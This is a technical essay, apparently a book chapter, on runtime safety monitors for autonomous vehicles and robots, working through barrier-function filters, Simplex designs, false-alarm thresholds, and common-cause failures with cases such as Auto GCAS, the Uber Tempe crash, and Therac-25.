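A switch gives full control to either the planner or the fallback controller. If the fallback controller always brakes at full strength, the ride may be jerky and the brakes may wear out early. A *barrier-function filter* instead corrects the planner's command by as little as possible. It lets the margin *h* shrink, but more slowly as *h* approaches zero.

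In the wall example, if *u* is the vehicle's acceleration towards the wall, the margin changes at a rate of −2*x*₂(1 + *u*). Suppose the designers decide that in any second the margin may fall at a rate no greater than its present size. The filter must then keep −2*x*₂(1 + *u*) + *h* at or above zero, so the acceleration may be at most *h*/(2*x*₂) − 1. Two metres from the wall, this gives the following limits:

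| Speed towards the wall | Margin *h* | What the filter permits | What a switch does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 m/s | 3.00 | Acceleration up to 0.5 m/s² | Passes any command |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.75 | Only braking, at 0.42 m/s² or harder | Passes any command |
| 2.0 m/s | 0 | Only full braking | Applies full braking |

If the planner's command is within the limit, the filter passes it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the nearest command that satisfies the limit. The filter intervenes earlier than the switch but more gently, and designers can adjust how early by changing how fast the margin may shrink.

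The Robotarium is a laboratory where people run their own programs on a group of small robots over the internet. According to Hobbs and colleagues, its operators cannot check every visitor's code, so they use a barrier-function filter to prevent collisions while keeping each experiment as close as possible to what the visitor intended.

A filter needs more calculation than a switch, and it has to find a permissible command every time. If the designers have defined the margin badly, even full braking may not satisfy the limit in some states, so Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a fallback controller for that case. A filter also leaves the planner in charge of everything the limit doesn't cover. This is useful when the planner is competent but slightly too fast, but an intruder who controlled the planner could still steer the cart slowly up to people.

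A third method edits the stream of commands. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes an enforcer that can delay or suppress a command and can insert one of its own between two ticks of the controller's clock. In the paper's cruise-control example, a car must stay more than 10 metres behind another that is travelling at 50 km/h. The controller calls for acceleration after one second, when the gap is still just under 100 metres, and the enforcer delays the command by 0.29 seconds. It later inserts a command to hold speed, suppresses another acceleration at a gap of 79 metres and inserts a deceleration. Without these changes, the car would have come too close. The enforcer is very cautious because it can be no more permissive than the designers' model, which allows acceleration only when the gap is above 100 metres.

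### When to give control back

An *unlatched* monitor returns control to the planner as soon as the check succeeds again. A *latched* monitor waits for a separate release condition, such as a fixed time, a particular position or a person's approval. The F-16's ground-avoidance system, for instance, keeps control until the aircraft is on a course that clears the ground.

Without a latch, the monitor in the wall example can switch rapidly between the two controllers, which engineers call *chatter*. The fallback controller brakes from 1.3 m/s, and at 0.2 m/s the monitor calculates that one more step of acceleration would still leave a tiny margin. It hands control back, the primary controller accelerates to 0.3 m/s, and the monitor intervenes again a tenth of a second later. Chatter wears out the brakes, and Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can make a machine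 unstable even if each works well alone.

Designers can prevent chatter by requiring a larger margin for returning control to the primary controller than for taking it away. Slagel and colleagues' proof rules require the release condition to imply the condition for letting the primary controller run. In their drone example, control returns only when the other aircraft has passed and is farther behind than the required separation. The cart's planner could resume by itself after the monitor has slowed the cart for a distant obstacle, but a latch is probably worth the delay after a full stop in front of a person.

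Separate monitors may trigger conflicting responses. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace. Separate monitors are easier to verify and replace than an integrated one, but the system then needs a way to choose between their responses. One existing system deals with the most critical danger first, so it may avoid the ground by leaving the permitted airspace. An integrated monitor could look for a manoeuvre that satisfies both limits, but it would cost much more to develop.

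### Black-Box Simplex: doing without a verified fallback

Unlike one that only brakes, a fallback controller that has to steer a cart off a road or keep fifteen aircraft apart is hard to verify. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to verify it. The fallback controller can be wrong, because the monitor checks each of the controller's plans before the device relies on it.

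The device starts with a stored plan that designers know to be permanently safe, such as staying where it is. At each step, the primary controller proposes one command, and the fallback controller builds a plan that begins with that command and ends somewhere safe. The monitor simulates the whole plan. If the plan is safe, the monitor stores it in place of the old one and the device carries out the proposed command. If the plan is unsafe or the check takes too long, the device carries out the next command of the stored plan.

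Mehmood and colleagues prove that the device always has a safe plan to follow, whatever the two controllers do, because the first plan is safe and the monitor replaces a safe plan only with another safe plan. A monitor that rejected everything would also satisfy this theorem, so they prove a second result, which they call transparency. The primary controller stays in command throughout if its commands are always recoverable, the fallback controller finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan.

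Two simulations tested the idea. In the first, twelve robots started around a circle and had to swap sides while staying at least 1.7 units apart. The monitor rejected the proposed plan ten times, but all the robots reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units. The second, harder test used F-16 aircraft whose fallback controller was a set of neural networks originally developed to keep two aircraft apart. The comparison system executed the networks' commands directly.

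| Aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex (limit 1,500 feet) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 175 feet, well inside the 500-foot near-collision distance | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Two aircraft collided | 1,500.5 feet |

Both systems were safe with four aircraft, but the networks caused much larger detours. With fifteen, the aircraft flew in a pattern something like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

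These results support the method's logic more than its use in the air. The fifteen aircraft had half a foot to spare, which is enough only if the monitor's model matches the aircraft's behaviour almost perfectly. Mehmood and colleagues also examined errors in the robots' sensors and motion, which added about two milliseconds of calculation, but the flights used an exact model. The aircraft simulation ran 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, so one computer handling all fifteen in turn would need about 16 seconds to check a one-minute plan. The controllers choose a new action every two seconds. The aircraft would remain safe on their stored plans but would rarely follow the primary controller.

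Black-Box Simplex could help the cart cross roads. A learned fallback controller could propose plans for reaching the kerb, and the monitor would let the cart leave the pavement only after checking and storing one. The monitor would also need a model of the traffic, which is much harder to write than a model of the cart's brakes.

### Monitors for learned controllers and unfamiliar scenes

Recent designs adapt Simplex to learned software. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026), a survey, describes Neural Simplex, in which the primary controller is a neural network, and Distributed Simplex, in which every member of a group has its own monitor. The survey warns that designers of a group must also examine how its members' decisions interact. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that Neural Simplex passes limited information from the safe controller back to the network so that the network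 causes fewer unnecessary trips. It proposes richer cooperation of this kind in perception, the software that turns sensor readings into a list of objects.

Simplex should also let a team retrain its planner without repeating the safety argument. Wan and colleagues caution that, as far as they know, nobody had stated precisely when this is true, and that a widely used way of certifying monitors violates the necessary conditions. For example, a new planner can weaken an unchanged monitor by retrying until a dangerous command gets through.

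A distance check does not show whether the planner has interpreted the scene correctly, so some researchers add a monitor that flags scenes unlike those in the training data. One common type is an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild ordinary images. It usually rebuilds unfamiliar images badly, so a large error serves as a warning.

Aslam, Habib and colleagues tried this on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park (*Connected Dependability Cage*, 2026). A person lay on the ground in the car's path, a posture missing from the training data. The monitor flagged the scene, the car made an emergency stop and the system recorded the images. After the team retrained the perception network on those images, it recognised the person and the monitor no longer flagged the scene. A second monitor compared a camera network with one that used laser range data. When the team put a picture of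 a car on a box in the road, the camera network classified it as a truck, but the laser network did not classify it as any kind of vehicle. The disagreement triggered an emergency stop.

The tests show that both monitors can work on a real car, but Aslam and colleagues describe the tests as qualitative and give no rates of false trips or missed detections. They also plan to switch from the learned perception to a simpler program that groups laser points into shapes, but they have not yet validated that switch. The unfamiliar-scene monitor had stopped the car for the person on the ground, but after the retraining it would no longer do so. The person's safety then depended on the perception network and the rest of the driving software responding correctly.

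A monitor that flags unfamiliar scenes also won't necessarily catch dangerous ones. It might flag a harmless carnival float but miss the person in the dark coat, who could look like an ordinary shadow. And if the monitor is a neural network, it is hard to verify. It makes sense to let such a monitor stop or slow the cart, but not to let it overrule the distance check when it classifies the scene as familiar.

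A vehicle can also drive safely and still fail its mission. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, simulated a car with a faulty planner that skipped required checkpoints, entered restricted areas or used up its fuel allowance. Over 108 runs, the car completed its mission 44% of the time. Adding a Simplex monitor for driving safety did not change that, because the planner's faulty commands caused no immediate danger. A monitor that also predicted whether the mission could still be completed raised the figure to 73%, though the car still entered restricted areas in some runs. For the cart, entering a forbidden area such as a railway crossing may be a safety matter, so designers should include such areas in the safety monitor's checks. A separate component can check delivery times and battery use, which keeps the safety monitor small enough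 to verify.

### What the guarantee assumes

A proof about a monitor holds only while the real device behaves as the proof assumes. The monitor needs a correct model, correct measurements, enough braking power and a computer that finishes its work on time. Suppose the cart is moving at 3 m/s and the monitor trips when the range sensor reads 3.9 metres, which should be just enough. A modest error in any one assumption still leads to a collision with a person standing in its path:

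| What is wrong | Speed at which the cart reaches the person |
| --- | --- |
| The model ignores a 1-in-12 downhill slope | 2.2 m/s |
| The sensor reads half a metre too long | 1.2 m/s |
| Worn brakes manage 1 m/s² instead of 1.5 | 1.7 m/s |
| The brakes close after 0.5 seconds instead of 0.3 | 1.3 m/s |

An attacker who falsifies the measurements could cause an error much larger than half a metre. Timing needs particular care with learned software. Nesti and colleagues point out that the usual software and processors for neural networks are designed for good average speed, so individual results can arrive late. They run the monitor and the fallback controller separately under a system with predictable timing, so a late result from the network can trigger a switch to the fallback controller.

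Hobbs and colleagues recommend adding a bounded error to the model and requiring the safe set to hold for every error within the bound. This restores the guarantee as long as the real error stays within the bound, but it shrinks the safe set. If the cart's designers allowed for all four errors in the table at once, the monitor would have to trip 26 metres from a person, and the cart could hardly use a busy pavement. At 1.5 m/s the distance falls to about 7 metres. Designers would probably do better to justify a smaller error bound by limiting the cart's speed on slopes and testing its brakes often.

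## Setting alarm thresholds so that people leave the monitor on

A cart that stopped 26 metres short of every pedestrian would hardly ever hit anyone, but its owner would soon look for a way to turn the monitor off. Designers therefore have to consider how users will react, as well as how well the cart brakes, when they choose the *threshold*, the reading at which the monitor trips. Setting the monitor to trip earlier reduces missed detections but causes more false trips.

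Suppose a monitor catches 99% of dangers while it is on, but stops the cart so often that staff switch the monitor off for a fifth of the cart's working hours. Overall, it catches about 79% of dangers. A monitor that catches only 95% but stays on all day protects people better.

### Why most trips are false

On each of its ten scans a second, the cart's monitor makes two checks, one for obstacles and one for forbidden areas. Suppose each check has a one-in-a-million chance of raising a false alarm. In an eight-hour day, a fleet of 1,000 carts makes

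1,000 carts × 20 checks a second × 28,800 seconds = 576 million checks

and so has about 576 false trips. If a cart meets a real danger once in every 1,000 hours, the fleet meets eight a day. Even if the monitor catches all eight, only 8 trips in 584, or about 1.4%, are real.

Nearly all checks happen when there is no danger, so even a tiny error rate produces far more false trips than real ones. For half the trips to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 72 million checks. At one in a million, an attendant who goes out to 100 stopped carts will find one or two that stopped because of a real danger. The attendant will probably begin restarting carts without looking.

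This calculation assumes the checks are independent, but a plastic bag that fools one scan will probably fool the next few too. There would then be fewer than 576 separate trips. They would cluster in places like a windy shop doorway, and the people who work there would lose patience first.

### Voting between channels

Designers can give the monitor several *channels*, each with its own sensor and calculation, and let them vote on whether to trip. Let *p* be the chance that one channel raises a false alarm in a check, and *q* the chance that it misses a real danger. The last two columns show the formulas' results for the fleet, with *p* at one in a million and *q* at 1%.

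| Channels that must agree to trip | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | False trips | Missed dangers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The only one | *p* | *q* | 576 a day | One every 12 or 13 days |
| One of two | 2*p* | *q*² | 1,152 a day | One in 3.4 years |
| Two of two | *p*² | 2*q* | One in 4.8 years | One every 6 days |
| Two of three | 3*p*² | 3*q*² | One in 19 months | One in 14 months |

If either of two channels can stop the cart, their false alarms add up, but a danger gets through only when both miss it. Requiring both to agree has the opposite effect. With three channels and a majority vote, two must make the same mistake at once, and there are three pairs that could do so. (The formulas leave out some much smaller terms.)

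The results look excellent because they assume that the channels fail independently. Voting does not prevent false trips from common-cause failures. If 1% of false alarms came from something that affects every channel, such as low sun, the two-of-three arrangement would still have about six false trips a day.

Which two-channel arrangement is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Hobbs and colleagues contrast lift doors with fighter aircraft. Lift doors that reopen for no reason are a small nuisance, since people can usually take the stairs, so designers can accept many false alarms to avoid closing the doors on someone. In a fighter, an unnecessary manoeuvre can ruin the mission.

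### Auto GCAS and the pilots who could turn it off

The system that saved the unconscious student pilot over Arizona is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or *Auto GCAS*. Earlier systems had only warned the pilot. *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* (Huffman, Skoog and colleagues, 1998) reported that so many of these warnings were unnecessary that pilots quickly learned to ignore them or turned the systems off. Flying into the ground was still the US Air Force's leading cause of lost aircraft.

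Auto GCAS continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. When the predicted path touches the terrain, the system begins a *fly-up*, the manoeuvre that saved the student, pulling up at about five times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues give its requirements in order of priority:

1. *Do no harm.* A fly-up must not injure the pilot, damage the aircraft or leave it uncontrollable. The system must not act during aerial refuelling, or when equipment it relies on has failed. With a faulty navigation unit, it might otherwise roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.
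2. *Do not interfere.* The system must not act during landings, and the pilot must be able to turn it off.
3. *Prevent collisions.*

The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* explains why a collision-avoidance system might put preventing collisions last among its priorities. Pilots will turn off a system that constantly interferes, and it will then provide no benefit. Unwanted fly-ups could also distract or disorient them.

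In 1995, researchers ran a flight study to find out what pilots would count as interference. Pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. They then rated the timing and their own anxiety, which helped show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. The researchers measured each pull-up by the *time available*, the number of seconds left until a full recovery would only just clear the ground. They set the nuisance threshold at 1.5 seconds. A fly-up that begins with less time than that is not a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have acted, but one that begins with less than zero is too late to avoid the ground.

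Previous efforts had defined nuisances by height above the ground, but no single height would suit both shallow and steep dives. At 400 knots, a jet loses about 54 metres of height in 1.5 seconds in a 10-degree dive and about 270 metres in a 60-degree dive.

The system can wait this long only because its recovery is so forceful. A gentler recovery would have to start earlier, when the pilot might still be planning to pull up. Better brakes on the cart would likewise let designers cut false trips without missing more dangers. If they could slow it at 3 m/s² in bad conditions instead of 1.5, the cart would need 2.4 metres to stop from full speed instead of 3.9.

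Lyons, Ho and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots for *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2015) and found that they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. In another study, cited by Hobbs and colleagues, a pilot thought that a single false fly-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. The test pilots also liked two arrows on the cockpit display that move together as a fly-up approaches. Lyons and colleagues caution that pilots could use the arrows to fly closer to the ground than they otherwise would, treating the safety system as a combat aid. These interviews explain why pilots might accept the system, but they don't measure how often ordinary squadron pilots leave it on.

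In flight tests, the system made 1,670 automatic fly-ups in 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command, part of the US Air Force. Many followed deliberate dives, so they are stronger evidence that the recovery works than that false fly-ups are rare. Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* reports a final low-level flight with no nuisance fly-ups and a total of more than 141 flight hours. Even no false fly-ups in 141 hours would be statistically compatible with a true rate of one every 47 hours.

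The rescue on May 5, 2016 was the system's fourth confirmed save. In *416th FLTS testers meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, the student told Thuloweit that his vision usually narrowed under such forces, but this time it had not narrowed before he passed out. The next thing he remembered was waking to his instructor's voice. He pulled up at once, but Auto GCAS had already begun the recovery. Pilots in his squadron routinely check that the system is on before takeoff. If he had switched it off because of earlier false fly-ups, he would have had only the warnings.

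### How many false trips are acceptable?

*14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) proposes limits on unwanted activations in a version of the system for small civilian aircraft. It separates *nuisance* activations, in which the system works as designed but acts unnecessarily, from *erroneous* ones, in which a fault such as an error in the terrain map causes an activation that may itself be dangerous. In cruise, it would allow one nuisance activation per 1,000 flight hours, but only one per 100,000 hours for erroneous activations that create a risk of collision.

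The cart fleet has 576 false trips in 8,000 hours, which is 72 times the proposed nuisance rate. Meeting that rate would leave eight false trips a day, so half of all trips would be real. That seems a reasonable target for the carts, although a false trip on a pavement is usually less alarming than one in the air.

LeClair and colleagues also recommend a *risk ratio*, the risk of collision when the system is in use divided by the risk when it isn't. A ratio below one means that the system prevents more collisions than it causes. Suppose that all eight dangers the fleet meets each day would end in a collision without a monitor, the monitor misses 1% of them, and one false trip in 1,000 causes a cyclist to ride into the back of the cart. Missed detections then lead to 0.08 collisions a day and false trips to 0.58, so the ratio is 0.66/8, or about 0.08. The monitor prevents over 90% of collisions,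 but false trips cause seven times as many of the remaining ones as missed detections do. Reducing false trips would therefore improve safety even if nobody ever turned the monitor off.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's automated driving system, and a human operator sat behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows how two decisions about automatic braking made the woman's safety depend on that operator.

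Uber's system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It kept switching between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and with each change it discarded its record of her movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, then waited one second without braking for it.

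Uber had programmed this one-second wait, which it called action suppression, because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently when it didn't need to. The wait was meant to give the software time to verify the hazard, or the operator time to take over, but no alert sounded when it began. Afterwards, the car would brake as hard as its software allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact. In Tempe, the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

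Removing the wait might not have been enough, because the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 m/s² per second. A rough calculation suggests that if the car had started braking under this limit as soon as the software recognised the emergency, it would still have been travelling at about 35 mph on impact. Under the limit Uber adopted after the crash, which was four times as high, the figure would have been about 23 mph.

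The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking could have acted separately, but it switched off automatically when Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and because the brakes had no rule for which command to follow if both systems sent one. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. The emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done less well.

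That left the operator, who looked down towards her phone for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one the previous autumn.

After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo to settle which system had priority, so the factory braking could stay on. It also removed the one-second wait and reported no increase in false alarms. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45 mph, so the wait may have been needed at the higher speed.

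Auto GCAS also waits to avoid false trips, but it acts while the aircraft can still recover, whereas Uber's wait began when the situation already called for emergency braking. If the cart's designers want a second to confirm each danger, they have to include it in the stopping distance, which rises from 3.9 to 6.9 metres. They could instead have the cart slow to 1.5 m/s at the first sign of an obstacle and check again on the way. At that speed it can stop in 1.2 metres, and a false alarm delays it by a few seconds instead of requiring a call to the attendant.

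### Who may switch the monitor off

An F-16 pilot can interrupt a fly-up, turn Auto GCAS off, or select a mode with smaller safety margins for flying low. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) treats the pilot's ability to intervene as part of doing no harm, since the system can be wrong. The pilot is also well placed to decide because he or she is trained, can see the situation and would be killed by a bad decision. A fleet manager who switches off a cart's monitor to catch up on late deliveries lacks such training, can't see the cart's situation and isn't personally in danger.

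In Tempe, starting the primary controller automatically disabled the Volvo's emergency braking, so the safeguard was missing while unverified software was driving. A designer should never let the primary controller turn the monitor off, whether by a direct command or as a side effect of starting up.

Exceptions can create the same problem less visibly. The cart may have to come within ten centimetres of a wall to reach its charger, so the monitor needs a shorter limit there. If the monitor relies on the planner to report docking, a faulty planner could trigger the shorter limit in the middle of a crowd. The monitor should instead detect the charger with its own sensor and allow only a very low speed during docking. The cart should also stop if supporting equipment fails. Auto GCAS stops intervening in that case, which is sensible in an aircraft with a pilot at the controls, but the cart has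 nobody on board to take over.

Technicians still need to be able to move a cart whose range sensor has broken. A technician could turn a key on the cart that disables the distance check and, through separate circuitry, limits the speed to 0.3 m/s, at which the cart can stop within about 12 centimetres. The motors would run only while the technician held down a button, and removing the key would turn the check back on. The technician's attention and the low speed would replace the missing check. The NTSB criticised Uber for turning off Volvo's systems without replacing all their functions.

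A remote operator needs less authority than this. To get the cart past a plastic bag, the operator could approve a single pass at 0.5 m/s while the monitor stays on with a shorter limit, since the cart can stop from that speed in about 23 centimetres. Changing the normal threshold should be as restricted as using the key, because setting the limit to zero metres effectively switches the check off.

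The cart should record every use of the key and every approved pass, much as Auto GCAS records each fly-up. If staff in one district override the monitor ten times as often as staff elsewhere, the designers should look for a cause of false trips there before retraining anyone.

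## Why the monitor should not share parts with the controller

Even a well-chosen threshold will not protect a person in the cart's path if the fault that makes the planner dangerous also stops the monitor. Suppose the planner and monitor run on one computer, which freezes while the motors are turning. Nothing is then checking the distance ahead, and the motors may keep running at the last speed the planner commanded.

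### What a shared cause does to the risk

Suppose the planner fails dangerously once per 1,000 hours and the monitor misses 1% of dangers. If the two fail independently, harm comes at a rate of 10⁻³ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ per hour, or once in 100,000 hours. Now suppose that 5% of the planner's dangerous failures also disable the monitor. The monitor catches none of those, and still misses 1% of the other 95%. The general formula is

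harm per hour = λ × (β + (1 − β) × *m*)

where λ is the rate of dangerous planner failures, β is the fraction of them that also disable the monitor, and *m* is the fraction the monitor misses while it is working. For the fleet of 1,000 carts, each working eight hours a day, the results are:

| Missed by a working monitor (*m*) | Planner failures that disable the monitor (β) | Harm per hour | Harm in the fleet |
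| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | None | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | Every 12 or 13 days |
| 1% | 5% | 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ | Every 2.1 days |
| 0.1% | 5% | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ | Every 2.5 days |
| None | 5% | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | Every 2.5 days |
| 1% | 1% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | Every 6 days |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | Every 11 days |

With β at 5%, making the monitor ten times better reduces harm by only 14%, and even a perfect monitor cannot bring harm below 5 × 10⁻⁵. Reducing β to 1% with the original monitor cuts harm by two-thirds. Designers who have a reasonably good monitor should therefore look for shared parts before they try to improve the monitor.

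The 5% is an assumption. Companies rarely have enough failure data to measure β, so engineers usually estimate it from a checklist of what the two systems have in common. The guidance in IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, gives values from about 0.5% to 10%.

### What the two end up sharing

Some shared parts are easy to find on a wiring diagram. Koopman's *Safety Critical Systems Can't Have Single Points of Failure* (2014) collects examples from the engineering literature, including power supplies and timing sources, and adds that electrical interference can affect two circuits simply because they are close together. Others, such as a mistaken requirement, appear on no diagram. On the cart, the list might look like this:

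| Shared | How one failure defeats both | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power | The supply fails, and brakes that need power to close stay open | A small separate battery, and brakes that springs close |
| Clock | The clock runs at half speed, so a 0.1-second time limit lasts 0.2 seconds and neither program detects the delay | A second clock |
| Memory | The planner writes outside its own area and changes the monitor's limit from 3.9 metres to 0.39 | Separate memory, or hardware that blocks such writes |
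| Processor | A crowded scene takes up all the computing time, and the distance check runs late | A separate processor |
| Sensor | Mud covers the lens, and both programs calculate that the path is clear | A second sensor, preferably of another type |
| Software library | The same faulty function converts the readings into metres for both | A few lines of separately written code |
| Design team | The same engineers forget about slopes twice | Different people for the monitor |
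| Specification | Both must detect objects taller than 40 cm, and someone is lying on the pavement | A separate hazard analysis |

Extra hardware does not help with the last two rows, which may matter most. Leveson and Turner (1993) wrote in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* that most computer-related accidents had come from errors in the requirements, such as conditions nobody had considered, and few from coding mistakes.

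Control and monitoring can share many parts even in a design with two chips. *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety* (Koopman, 2014) describes the electronic throttle of the 2005 Toyota Camry, which had a main processor and a separate monitor chip. One program on the main processor, known at trial as Task X, both calculated the throttle angle and ran most of the safety checks. If it stopped, most of the checks would stop too. The watchdog timer would not have caught this, because a separate timer routine kept sending the expected signal. The accelerator pedal had two sensors in case one failed, but both signals went through the same input circuit.

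One check did run on the monitor chip. According to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016), if Task X had stopped and the driver then pressed or released the brake, the check would force the throttle to idle about 200 milliseconds later. But Koopman notes that drivers who were already braking might have to lift their foot completely off the brake to trigger it, which few people would do in a car that was speeding up.

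Koopman was an expert witness for the plaintiffs in a 2013 trial over a fatal Camry crash, but he had not seen the source code. The jury awarded $3 million. Toyota disputes that the throttle system is flawed, and NASA engineers who investigated it earlier found no "smoking gun", though Koopman says they did not exonerate the system either. The case is relevant mainly because it shows how a design can add a second chip and still leave the important checks on the first.

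### Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave at least six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, causing deaths and serious injuries. It treated patients with either electrons, which magnets spread over the target area, or X-rays, which it made by firing a much stronger electron beam into a piece of foil. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam. If the turntable was in the wrong position when the strong beam came on, the beam could hit the patient directly.

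Models before the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine had used software mainly for convenience. Computing Cases' *System Safety* explains that the Therac-25 was entirely under software control, and that its designers removed many of the hardware interlocks that had prevented dangerous combinations of settings. The same software now set up the treatment and checked that the setup was safe.

Leveson and Turner report that the Therac-20, an earlier model than the Therac-25, contained the same software error implicated in the Therac-25 deaths at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, but its hardware interlocks limited the consequences. The Therac-25 lacked those interlocks, so comparing the two machines is close to an experiment on removing an independent safeguard, although the comparison covers only one error and the machines differed in other ways.

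During the overdoses, the beam was also so intense that it saturated the chambers measuring the dose, and they gave a low reading. A sensor that fails in the conditions it is supposed to detect has the same effect as a shared part, even if it has its own wiring and power.

The manufacturer's first safety analysis left out the software, on which safety almost entirely depended. After an accident in Hamilton, Ontario, the company blamed a switch, changed it and claimed that safety had improved by a factor of 100,000. Leveson and Turner suspect that somebody had multiplied the switch's failure probability by those of the other interlocks. Such a calculation assumes that the switch and the other interlocks fail independently, and it leaves out software failures.

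In February 1987, the US Food and Drug Administration concluded that software alone could not ensure safe operation, and it required a hardware interlock on the turntable. The manufacturer also added a circuit that shut off the beam after a single pulse if the radiation was too high. This circuit worked without information about the patient's prescription or the software's internal state, so it protected against errors nobody had found yet.

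Thirty years later, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups still in use. On the cart, an emergency stop button that only sends a message to the planner would be such a backup.

### How far apart to put them

Designers can separate the monitor by degrees, and each step removes some shared causes:

| Where the monitor runs | What can still disable both | Main cost |
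| --- | --- | --- |
| As a program on the planner's computer | Almost anything that stops the computer | Very little |
| In its own partition on that computer | Chip faults, power loss, errors in the software that separates them | Setting up the partitions and proving that they work |
| On a safety island in the same chip | Damage to the chip, and any supply, clock or input that the island shares | A more specialised main chip |
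| On a separate microcontroller | A shared sensor or battery | A cheap chip and a second program |
| In a separate system with its own sensors and power | A wrong specification, worn brakes, physical damage to both | More parts to buy, fit and maintain |

A *hypervisor* is a program that creates the partitions in the second row. It gives each piece of software fixed memory and processor time, so the planner cannot overwrite the monitor's limits or use up the monitor's time. A *safety island* is a small group of processor cores that runs separately from the rest of a large chip. Nvidia's Orin, a processor for cars and robots, has one.

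Some islands run the same instructions on two cores in *lockstep*, and a circuit compares the results. Lockstep detects a flipped bit in one core but, like voting between identical copies, misses mistakes in the program. *Encoded execution* needs only one core. The program attaches a check pattern to its numbers, and most hardware faults spoil the pattern. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) finds that either method can bring a car's safety path up to the strictest grade in the car industry's standard. It adds that putting every part of a safety design on a single driver-assistance computer defeats the purpose of redundant paths.

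If the monitor and controller share a chip, its hardware faults are probably a smaller cause of common failure for the cart than software crashes, overloaded processors and dirty shared sensors. Koopman's figures for the Camry suggest that a chip has a hardware fault every 10,000 to 100,000 hours and that perhaps 2% of these are dangerous, which is 0.2 to 2 dangerous faults per million hours. For 430,000 cars driven an hour a day, even the lower rate gives 31 a year. On the cart, these faults would add between 2% and 20% to the 10⁻⁵ rate of harm with an independent monitor, because the cart's planner makes dangerous mistakes far more often than its chip breaks down. Chip faults would matter more if the planner were much better.

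The car industry developed a middle course for electronic accelerators, called *E-Gas*. *EGAS Architecture Concept*, an engineer's summary, describes its three levels. Level 1 runs the engine. Level 2 checks that what level 1 is doing is permissible, usually on the same processor. Level 3 includes a separate monitoring chip, which checks that the processor is still fit to run the other two. It does so with questions, typically in this way:

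1. The monitoring chip sends the processor a number.
2. The processor uses that number in a set of test calculations and returns the result.
3. The chip compares the result with the correct answer and checks that it arrived within a set time.
4. After too many wrong or late answers, the chip cuts off the throttle through its own connection.

A processor that has lost part of its program or can no longer calculate correctly might still pass an ordinary watchdog check, but it is much less likely to pass the question-and-answer test. Neither test would detect the cart's mistake about the dark coat, so the cart still needs its distance check at level 2.

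E-Gas also requires a proof test of the shut-off path in every driving cycle.

Manufacturers now sell hardware for this arrangement. dSPACE offers a three-layer version on a computer for prototype vehicles. Texas Instruments (2023) explains how one of its microcontroller families can run levels 1 and 2, with an external device for level 3. The same manual claims no *hardware fault tolerance* for the chip, so designers cannot count on it to keep performing its safety function after a single hardware fault. A chip can have many safety features and still carry that limitation, so buyers have reason to check for it.

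A monitor on a separate microcontroller, with its own range sensor, a small battery and a direct line to the brakes, seems worth the money for a 400 kg cart among pedestrians. A 5 kg robot moving at 1 m/s has only 2.5 joules of kinetic energy, so running the monitor in a partition on the robot's main computer could be enough.

### Flight termination on rockets

A rocket that veers towards a town cannot stop and wait, so making it safe means destroying it, or at least cutting its thrust, over an empty area. The *flight termination system* does this, and it has some of the strictest separation rules for any monitor.

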